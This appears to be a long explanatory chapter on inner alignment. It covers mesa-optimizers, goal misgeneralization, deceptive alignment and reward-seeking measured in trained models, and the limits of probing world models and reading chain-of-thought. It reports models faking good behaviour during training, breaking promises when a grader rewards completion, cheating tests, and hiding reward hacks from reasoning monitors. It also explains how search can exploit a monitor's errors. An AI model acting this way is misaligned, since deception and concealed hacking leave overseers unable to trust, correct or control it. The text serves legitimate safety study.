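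In their terms, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it isn't an optimizer. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to improve its training score, is one. If gradient descent finds a network that also searches, gradient descent is the *base optimizer* and the network is the *mesa-optimizer*. The training score is the *base objective*, and whatever the network searches for is the *mesa-objective*. The relationship looks like this:

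$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$

Training chooses the weights $\theta$ by how well the resulting behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$. It never compares the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ with $O_{\text{base}}$ directly, so it can select any mesa-objective that produces the right behaviour during training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, and they lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door and a red chair.

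Hubinger and colleagues call the mismatch between the two objectives the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem* is the mismatch between the base objective and what the designers wanted. The warehouse arm's planner is an optimizer, but engineers wrote both its search and its cost function, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer would have to form in the arm's learned parts. In a coding agent, the language model makes most of the decisions, and it is entirely learned.

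### When would training favour a learned search?

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument concerns variety. Let an environment contain $N$ different situations, each needing its own policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuned responses, which it has to divide among the $N$ situations, or on building a search that supplies $x$ bits in whichever situation comes up. If such a search costs $f(x)$ bits to build, the best choice is

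$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \dfrac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$

Let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two situations, the best $x$ is 1, and search adds almost nothing to the 5,000 bits of tuning available for each. With 100 situations, the best $x$ is 50. Each situation then gets 75 bits from tuning and 50 from search, for a total of 125, compared with 100 from tuning alone. With 200 situations, all 10,000 bits go into search. The choice of $f$ is arbitrary, and the paper calls its formula a toy model, but the formula explains why a network that constantly faces new situations might do better by working out answers as it goes.

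A search procedure can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. The rules for finding a path through any maze may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training that favours simple networks may favour search. Large networks with memory have more room for search. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because it favours answers prepared in advance. Gradient descent must also reach the search procedure by small steps that each improve the score, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve it.

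The presence of people in the environment could also help produce a mesa-optimizer. People plan, so predicting them may require machinery that can reason about planning, and a network might reuse that machinery to choose its own actions.

A language model trained to write software meets most of these conditions. It is trained on a huge variety of problems, learns from human text and can use its written reasoning as memory. The warehouse arm's predictor meets fewer of the conditions, because it is trained only on boxes and a gripper, and a hand-written planner already does the searching.

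It is still unclear how often training produces explicit search. Search works well in a new situation only if the network can identify its options, predict their consequences and judge the results. Otherwise a collection of habits may do better. Participants in the online discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* also dispute the idea that training favours search processes with simple objectives. One argues that training favours networks that have a short description as a whole, and that the goal within such a network may not be simple in any sense people would recognise.

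### Agents that learned to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, which makes planning ahead important. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network had no simulator of the game and no search procedure, but it could update its memory several times before each move. It solved more puzzles when it had extra updates. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) cite this work in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* as evidence that planning can emerge without being built in and carry over to harder problems than those in training.

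Better play after a pause is only indirect evidence, since the network might use the extra time for something else. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined the internal activity of this type of agent. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this activity whether the agent would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The probes could predict both, so the network represented moves it had not yet made. These plans became more accurate as the network had more time to compute.

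Bush and colleagues then changed the plans in puzzles with a short route and a long one by adding the probe's directions for the long route to the network's activity. The agent tended to take the long route, so the internal plan influenced its moves. The researchers also found that the plans formed through something resembling a search that extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

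This is good evidence for learned planning and much weaker evidence for a mesa-objective. The agent planned to solve the puzzle, which was what its training rewarded, and nobody found a separate goal inside it. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulated foraging world, where recurrent agents trained without a built-in model learned to remember food patches and plan ahead. In both cases the tasks required planning and the networks had memory, consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' conditions.

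### Learning the wrong goal without a search

*Goal misgeneralization* is a broader problem. Ngo and colleagues define it as behaviour that competently advances the wrong goal in a new setting. They contrast it with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so it always made sense to collect every key. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

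A small network could behave this way without planning, by learning to move towards the nearest key. So goal misgeneralization doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer could in principle have the right goal. A capable search is dangerous when its goal matches the intended one only in familiar conditions.

A world-model-centric system can reach that combination without learning any search, because its engineers build the search in. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and scores its plans with a learned reward model. A more accurate world model should reduce ordinary mistakes, but if the reward model is biased, better predictions help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

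Suppose the warehouse replaces the arm's goal photograph with a network trained to recognise well-stocked shelves, and the well-stocked shelves in the training pictures never show dark gaps. A single row of boxes along the front edge would hide the gaps as well as a full shelf would. An arm with a poor world model might knock the row over while building it, but an arm with a good one would complete the row and leave the shelf behind it empty. Adding more recordings of how boxes move, the usual remedy for model exploitation, would therefore make this failure more reliable.

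### Deceptive alignment

The most serious case is a mesa-optimizer that behaves well because it expects training to change it otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment* and name three conditions for it. The mesa-optimizer must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, understand that it is being selected for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

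"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a robot on a small grid to illustrate why a system with a different goal might behave well during training. Training rewards the robot for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It is trained for two rounds, then runs for three more with its weights fixed. If it goes to B in the first round, training corrects its goal and it goes to A in every later round, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understood this would go to A until training ended and then switch to B.

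Once a network reliably fakes good behaviour, training puts little pressure on its hidden goal to change, because the goal no longer affects its score. Hubinger and colleagues call this crystallizing. They also argue that many goals could lead a network to fake good behaviour while comparatively few match the designers' objective, so deception could be the more likely result once the three conditions hold. That argument depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, which counting goals can't establish.

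There is also reason to expect training to erode deception. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a schemer, which plays along with training to serve a long-term goal, with a *fitness-seeker*, which directly pursues whatever gets it selected. Both have one goal that applies everywhere, but the schemer also has to reason that it should stop playing along if a better strategy appears. If it never uses that reasoning during training, the reasoning may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

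The warehouse arm doesn't meet the first two conditions, because its planner starts over with each call and its world model represents neither training nor engineers. A coding agent can easily meet the second condition, since language models have learned how developers train them and a self-improving agent reads its own code. Whether such an agent would meet the first is less clear, because an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to protect a goal for later.

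Some coding agents keep memories between tasks, which could carry a goal forward. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a network that stores information across training episodes was "completely hypothetical". The memory files that these agents write now carry information between sessions in a similar way, but outside the network.

### Can a predictor remain a predictor?

LeCun's proposed architecture, which has a separate world model, cost module and planner, is the usual test case for whether modular design prevents inner optimizers. The online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, with the long discussion beneath it, contains most of the arguments on both sides.

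If training tends to discover search because search is useful, a system that already has a search should gain less from discovering another, which is a reason for optimism. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about built-in tree search, and add that training a network directly to predict the reward avoids some inner misalignment, because the network then has to predict accurately even where a wrong prediction would have led to good behaviour. One commenter on the LeCun essay is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model, since engineers can tailor its structure and learning algorithm to that job.

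Another commenter replies that each module may do its own job better by optimizing something. This is more plausible for predicting a chess player's next move, which may require looking for good moves, than for predicting where a pushed box will slide, which a network can do without searching. The world model may need to search even if the planner also does, because the planner can only rank predictions that the world model has already made.

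The other worry, raised in the LeCun essay, is that the world model or the configurator could start to learn policies of its own if engineers train all the modules together. LeCun's paper doesn't explicitly propose joint training. A commenter suspects some joint training because gradients from the cost can flow back through the world model. That is weak evidence, because a planner can also use those gradients to improve a sequence of actions while the world model's weights stay fixed.

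Whether a predictor could develop a different goal depends on which errors update which weights. Maes and colleagues trained their small world model without any rewards, and the V-JEPA 2 researchers froze their encoder before training the predictor. Neither procedure favours predictions that lead to one outcome over another. If engineers instead trained a predictor to make the resulting plans score better, it could improve that score by making useful actions look better than they are. It would then influence decisions as well as forecast their results, whether or not it contained a search.

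### Where the risk sits in a world-model-centric system

When the predictor learns from fixed recordings, it is the part of the system least likely to develop a separate goal, because predicting falsely to steer the arm would only increase its training error. The case is less clear when the arm collects its own training data, because a prediction can then change what the arm does and therefore what the next recordings contain. Even so, ordinary training scores each prediction against existing recordings, so it doesn't directly reward the predictor for making future recordings easier to predict.

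It is harder to keep goals out of a model that predicts people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a model might need to contain something close to human judgement, including motives. When a warehouse worker reaches towards a box, for example, a good model has to represent what the worker is trying to do. That simulated intention is harmless as long as the planner treats it as a fact about the worker. Problems could arise if another module learned to use the same part of the model to choose the system's own actions, or if the model simulated someone with bad intentions and the system acted on that simulated person's advice. Current robot models are a long way from either scenario.

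The critic can be dangerous without doing any search itself. It learns to predict future cost from past experience, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a network is underdetermined in unfamiliar situations because many functions fit the same data. The planner will minimize whatever cost function the critic learns, so that function is much like a mesa-objective, except that the search is hand-written. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think built-in search removes some causes of misalignment but doesn't guarantee the right goal.

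A policy network is more likely to learn a different goal, a risk the built-in planner was supposed to remove. Planning is slow, so engineers have good reason to train a fast network to imitate the planner, and LeCun's design includes this option. If every goal photograph in training showed boxes on a shelf with a blue edge, the network might learn to put boxes next to blue edges. Given a photograph of a grey shelf, the planner would still work, because it compares predicted states with the photograph, but the policy might carry the box to a blue pallet across the aisle. Writing a better cost function wouldn't help until the engineers retrained the policy. Dreamer's policies have the same weakness, since they act without evaluating the cost.

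LeCun's configurator may be the most worrying part, though he describes it in too little detail to be sure. It breaks tasks into subgoals and adjusts the other modules, so it has to handle widely varied tasks and account for long-term results. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search under those conditions. Engineers would probably have to judge the configurator by task outcomes, because there is no record of correct subgoals for it to copy. A configurator with a mistaken goal could direct an accurate world model towards that goal just by choosing subgoals and weights.

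### Two ways for a coding agent to acquire a goal

A self-improving coding agent can acquire an unintended goal in its language model's weights when developers train the model, or in the scaffold around the model when selection changes the scaffold.

Selection among scaffolds has produced something that nearly fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one edit made an agent write several solutions and have another model choose the best. The archive search was the base optimizer, and its objective was the benchmark score. The agent it found runs its own search, with the other model's rating of a patch as the objective. If that model favored short patches with confident comments, the agent would be optimizing for those, and the archive search could still select it as long as its benchmark score held up. This inner objective is easier to inspect than a goal in the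 model's weights because it is at least partly written in a prompt.

Selection can also spread a habit without any inner search. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. All the copies face the same conditions in each generation, and those whose choice goes unrewarded leave no descendants. Let $f$ be the share of copies that choose the task and $p$ the probability that selection rewards that choice. If every rewarded agent leaves the same number of copies, the lineage's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

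$p \ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$

This is highest when $f = p$. If people reward finishing the task over following the rule 90% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule 90% of the time. If a benchmark never checks the rule, $p = 1$ and the fastest-growing lineage always breaks it. Rule-breaking would spread more slowly in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where low-scoring agents can still become parents.

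### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A more familiar worry about training the language model is that, as long as the grader rewards helping, a model can score equally well whether it wants to help its users or just does what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

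Suppose the behaviour is a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, a one-line "comprehension" or a loop. The researchers generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, which imply that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops. They train one copy of the model on these. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set shows an AI model acting on the preferences, so there is nothing to imitate. If the first copy uses comprehensions at a rate $q_1$ and the second at a rate $q_2$, the measure is

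$\Delta = \ln\dfrac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \ln\dfrac{q_2}{1-q_2}$

Each term is the log-odds, which keeps the measure useful when a rate is close to 0 or 1. A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Setting the grader against the users matters because a model that learned only that its grader likes comprehensions might reasonably conclude that users like them too. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it identified the right authority each time.

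They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

In the clearest example, from a test of honesty, the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor, and completing the task meant breaking it.

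| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do that. They showed that much of its honesty depended on what it thought its grader would reward. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent.

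Training a model to cheat strengthens this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been taught to cheat tests, and its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on one family of models, so it doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always have the same effect.

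Højmark and colleagues call the tendency *reward-seeking*, which isn't quite the same as mesa-optimization. Their test detects whether the model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. It can't show whether the model searches internally, or whether approval is its final goal or a means to another goal. Seeking approval as a means to another goal would be deceptive alignment, but the two cases look alike as long as a grader is present.

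### Why varied training might favour it

A trait can spread through training without being rewarded itself. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, whose selection term says that the average level of a trait $s$ changes in proportion to its covariance with fitness $w$:

$\Delta \bar{s} = \dfrac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$

Suppose a model begins 10% of its attempts by guessing what the tests check. Those attempts pass 60% of the time, and the rest pass 50% of the time. If each round of training copied the mix of attempts that passed, the habit would grow from 10% to about 12% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a small advantage can accumulate and why a habit that never occurs can't spread this way.

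*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the idea in a simple simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward function did not include the trait, but the trait became more common when it occurred with good actions and less common when it occurred with bad ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a real language model. Its developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they combined a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward. After fitting one constant on a single run, they also predicted reward gains across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

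Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring these pressures and predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The reason is much the same as in Hubinger and colleagues' formula. With 1,000 training updates in one environment, a skill specific to that environment gets all 1,000. If those updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each environment-specific skill gets only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy model of this effect, finds that enough variety in environments can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare.

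That depends on learning in one environment carrying over to the others. A commenter on the essay points out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader, so reward-seeking has competitors. Good character may be another. OpenAI trained a model mostly on ordinary tasks, with a small fraction aimed at beneficial traits, and reports that its alignment improved broadly, including in situations that data didn't cover. Varied training therefore seems to strengthen whatever general strategies it rewards, and developers have some control over which strategies those are.

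Neither result should apply to a planner like the warehouse arm's. Its predictor learns from prediction errors on recordings, and its search uses a fixed cost function, so no reward reinforces a habit of pleasing a grader. The arm also has no concept of a grader, which such a habit would depend on.

The theory of trait spread should apply to the parts of a world-model-centric system that learn from rewards, such as a policy trained in imagined environments or a configurator judged on many tasks. More varied training would favour whatever trait worked across those tasks. In a robot that has no information about its own training, this trait might be a harmless skill or a crude shortcut, like always moving towards blue edges. It could be reward-seeking if engineers built the policy on a language model, which has already learned what graders are. That possibility remains a prediction, because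 Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they tested.

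## Can people read what the system intends to do?

An unintended goal would matter less if people could spot it in a plan and stop the plan in time. World-model-centric systems look promising for this, because they predict the results of a plan before acting on it. Coding agents instead leave a record of code and ordinary text.

### The case for reading plans

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov argues that LeCun's architecture would make *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained network, much easier. The agent plans explicitly, using a world model that only makes predictions. If engineers can decode the model's hidden states, they can see which future the agent is aiming for and block any plan that would lead to catastrophe. Vendrov accepts that a powerful enough agent could learn to evade the check, but thinks the transparent structure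 gives defenders a big advantage.

The warehouse arm's chosen plan comes with a predicted latent state after each block of five movements. A reviewer would want to know whether any of these states shows the gripper passing through somebody's hand. The reviewer can find out only if the latent states contain that information in a form that some decoder can extract. The decoder also has to stay accurate on unusual plans, which most need checking but least resemble its training data.

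The modules also have to keep their roles for people to be able to read what the system intends to do. If engineers replace the planner with a fast policy network, the arm moves without producing a predicted future to inspect. If they train the modules together, the world model might start to influence decisions as well as forecast their results. Vendrov lists this as an open question.

Commenters on the essay are less hopeful. One objects that the world model is still "a big old pile of vectors", no easier to read than any other network. Another thinks interpretability is extraordinarily hard in this design, though even harder in the alternatives. Vendrov replies that the explanation for an action at least has a known form: the agent chose the action because it predicted that doing so would lead to a low-cost state. With a policy network, a reviewer would have to work out the agent's aim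 from the network's internal activity.

That reply holds for the warehouse arm. Its aim is the goal photograph, which anyone can look at, so only its predictions need decoding.

### What a probe can find

The usual tool is the *linear probe*, which Bush and colleagues also used on their Sokoban agents. Researchers record the model's latent state $z$ for thousands of frames, along with the true value $y$ of something they care about, such as a ball's position. They then fit the best weighted sum:

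$\hat{y} = w \cdot z + b$

Researchers score the probe on frames that weren't used to train it. The score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. Probes are kept simple because a large network might compute the ball's position itself, which would reveal little about how the model represents that position.

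In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models that had learned the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the console's memory. The best linear probes for *Breakout* scored as follows.

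| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We can learn little about the models from the last two rows, because the same probe works just as well on the raw pixels. The ball is a better test. Both models represent its horizontal position fairly well, but an $R^2$ of 0.58 for the vertical position means the probe's typical error is about 65% of that position's normal spread. Using a small neural network as the probe raised the horizontal scores to 0.91 but barely improved the vertical ones.

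A probe's score also depends on where in the network researchers attach it. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 while a nonlinear one scored 0.91, so the layer did encode the position, but not as a simple direction.

In *Pong*, which is simpler and has no bricks, linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 with IRIS and 0.98 with DIAMOND. The busier game was therefore harder to read, which suggests that a warehouse may be harder still, though two games are weak evidence of a trend.

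### Information the model contains but may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model's predictions might not depend on it. To find out, researchers can use a *causal intervention*, changing the hidden state as Bush and colleagues did to alter their agents' routes. Zhang shifted IRIS's hidden state $h$ along the probe's direction $\hat{w}$ by an amount $\alpha$:

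$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$

Larger shifts changed the model's predictions for *Breakout* more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of equal shifts along the ball's.

Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang also reports no comparison with random directions, and pushing a network's state further in almost any direction could change its output more.

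Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test. Their world model uses a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two discs bouncing around a square arena. They asked whether a single edit to that state could make the model predict what would happen if one disc had a different velocity. After the edit, the model had to run for 12 steps without new observations or further corrections.

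The researchers built the edit by comparing hidden states for 1,024 pairs of situations that differed only in one velocity component, then extracting the main directions in which those states differed. A simple formula converted any requested velocity change into a distance along each direction. The edit worked with four directions but not with one or two.

The researchers repeated the method, without changing it, on three newly trained models. Two passed in situations both with and without relevant collisions. The third failed in those without, where only 71% of its predictions met all the criteria. Random edits of the same size failed on all three models, so the successful edits did more than disturb the network.

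Editing a disc's position gave a very different result. The intended edit passed the basic accuracy test on every model, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. The position changes were small compared with the arena, so the original prediction may already have been close enough to pass. Without those comparisons, the position edit would have looked like a success. Zhang's ball and paddle results are also about position, and they lack such a comparison.

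### A moving target

Even a good direction may not stay good for long. *Compact but Moving*, a follow-up by Chen and Liu (2026), tracked what happened to their velocity edits as the model ran. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of the change in the hidden state, measured by squared length, still lay along the original four directions. The rest had spread into other directions.

The change was still fairly simple, but its directions depended on the situation. A matrix $J_k$, called the Jacobian, describes how a small change to the state at step $k$ alters the state at step $k+1$. Multiplying the matrices carries the original edit $\delta_0$ forward:

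$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0$

When Chen and Liu carried the four directions forward this way, the new directions captured 87–97% of the change after one step and 88–98% after twelve. The results were similar for a different type of recurrent network.

A monitor that watched the original four directions would therefore lose track of most of the edit almost immediately. A reviewer of a long plan might need to recalculate the directions at each imagined step, or fit a separate probe for each step. Each newly trained model also had its own directions, so they would have to be found again after retraining. These experiments tracked edits rather than probes, in a world of two discs, and a probe for something simpler might keep working for longer.

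### Checking plans that a search has selected

A planner can exploit a decoder's mistakes just as it exploits those of a world model, which makes small error rates much less reassuring.

Suppose a decoder misses the danger in 1% of the imagined futures in which the arm hits a hand, and its misses are independent. If a reviewer uses it once, on a finished plan, a dangerous plan gets through 1% of the time. Now suppose engineers put the decoder inside the search, so that the planner discards every flagged future and takes the cheapest one left. If 300 of its 3,000 futures are dangerous shortcuts, the chance that the decoder misses at least one is

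$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$

The missed shortcut may then be the remaining option that scores best for the planner. Rejecting a finished plan and asking for another creates a milder version of the same problem. If the planner keeps proposing dangerous plans, the decoder will wrongly approve one of the first ten about 10% of the time.

Reading a system's plans can expose a bad aim, but it is much less useful for catching a wrong prediction, because even a perfect decoder would show only what the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a box will balance on the edge of a shelf, the reviewer will see a balanced box. The model's own scores barely separate its bad plans from its good ones, so the reviewer would need some other reason to doubt the plan.

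### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

No decoder can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) classifies world models by what their latent states must preserve. Some reconstruct the whole image, while V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel can drop visual detail. *Value-equivalent* models such as MuZero can drop even more, because they need only what affects rewards and the choice of action.

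Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the best total reward available after history $h$ if the system takes action $a$. Suppose two histories give every action the same value:

$Q^*(h,a) = Q^*(h',a) \quad \text{for every action } a$

A value-equivalent encoder $e$ may then map $h$ and $h'$ to the same latent state, in which case any decoder $g$ gives the same answer for both.

In the warehouse, let $h$ be a scene with an empty space behind a box and $h'$ the same scene with a worker's hand in that space. If the reward counts only boxes on the shelf, and hitting a hand doesn't slow the arm down, the two scenes have the same values. The latent state is then sufficient for the task but not for safety, because even a reviewer who decoded it perfectly couldn't tell the two scenes apart.

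This shows only what the objective permits. A trained network often keeps information it doesn't need, and a hand usually affects something the model has to predict. The warehouse arm's model is also more likely than MuZero's to represent hands, because it learned without rewards, so its training didn't favor keeping only what matters for stacking boxes. But if very few of the recordings showed hands, representing them would have barely reduced the training error.

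According to Kim, a latent state should keep what its role requires and discard what interferes, so preserving more information doesn't necessarily make it better. But a safety reviewer may need a detail that is useless for a task such as stacking boxes.

An exact *belief state* gives the probability of every possible state of the world, given the history. In theory, it would support correct decisions for any reward, including one that counts injuries, but real models only approximate it.

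Engineers can instead train the model to predict specific hazards, such as contact with a hand, alongside its other predictions. This forces the latent state to keep the relevant information, but only for hazards that somebody thought to include. Decoding the predicted state into an image may not reveal an omission, because a decoder trained to produce realistic images fills in whatever the latent state lacks. For example, it might draw a space as empty because most such spaces are empty.

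Kim describes another gap, between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen if the system acted differently. Suppose every recording comes from careful operators who stopped the arm whenever a worker came near. The recordings would contain no collisions, so the model might learn that workers near the arm don't get hurt. It could then predict no injuries even for a plan that keeps the arm moving, and the decoded future would look safe.

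### A reporter that learns what people would believe

Even if the latent state contains the hazard, engineers still have to train a *reporter*, a network that answers questions about that state, and the training answers usually come from people. The reporter might learn to give the answer a person would believe, even where the model represents something else. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*.

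For example, if the warehouse arm has a force sensor in its gripper, its world model can represent that a box's contents are crushed even when the box looks fine on camera. The engineers want to know when contents are crushed, so they show people 1,000 video clips, ask whether each box is damaged, and train a reporter on the answers. In 20 of the clips, the contents are crushed but the damage isn't visible, so people label those boxes undamaged.

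| Reporter | Matches the labels | Correct about the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what the model represents | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Reports what a viewer would conclude | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |

Training favours the second reporter because it matches the labels better. This reporter only has to check whether the box looks intact, which doesn't require a sophisticated theory of human judgement.

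If the engineers opened all the boxes and corrected the labels, the result would reverse. If they instead removed the 20 misleading clips, both reporters would score 980 out of 980, and training might produce either one. They could hope that the accurate reporter is simpler, but whether it is depends on how the model represents damage and appearance.

The remedy is only tedious for boxes, but the problem becomes much harder when the model represents things that no person can check, because the cases that matter then have no reliable labels. Engineers couldn't tell which reporter they had trained, even if it answered every question with a known answer correctly. The guardrails discussed earlier have the same problem, since a classifier trained to detect danger may learn to detect whatever looks dangerous to the people who labelled its examples.

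### Code, reasoning and weights

People can learn much more from some of a coding agent's records than from others. Its code edits are the easiest to check. A *diff*, the standard display of changed lines, shows what the agent altered, and an archive links each version to its parent. Reviewers used this history to find the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

A readable edit can still have an unclear effect, especially if it changes a prompt. For example, an agent might add the instruction "prefer the smallest change that makes the tests pass" to its own scaffold. This sounds like good engineering advice, but it might also encourage the agent to fix the plus-sign bug by deleting the check on email addresses, which is a one-line change. The effect depends on how the language model responds to the instruction, which the diff doesn't show.

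Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this text is part of how a model solves hard problems. The model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Some of the work therefore has to pass through text that a person can read.

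But the text may leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests in which models' reasoning was not always faithful. A model might give a sensible explanation of a patch without mentioning that it relied on a guess about the hidden tests.

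The weights are the hardest part to read. Comparing two versions shows which numbers changed but not what the changes mean. In Recursive Self-Editing, for example, a reviewer can read the agent's program but not the add-on that the agent builds for the weights. Probes and interventions work on language models too, with the same limits as in world models. Behavioural tests, such as changing a model's beliefs about its grader, give indirect evidence about its motives.

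### A penalty that reached the reasoning

If a model openly discusses cheating in its reasoning, an obvious response is to penalise the discussion. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did something like this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, including Argon.

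During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by how often those terms appeared would have wrongly thought it was improving.

If those features fairly indicate the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty greatly changed the model's vocabulary, had less effect on whether it mentioned a hack at all, and apparently didn't prevent hacks.

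The report also describes a comparable run after developers removed the grader's access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google uses the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models on coding tasks they could cheat at. Some runs included a common term that discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour:

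$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' outputs differ. Models trained with this term learned to cheat while their written reasoning described genuinely solving the problem, even though nobody had told them to hide anything.

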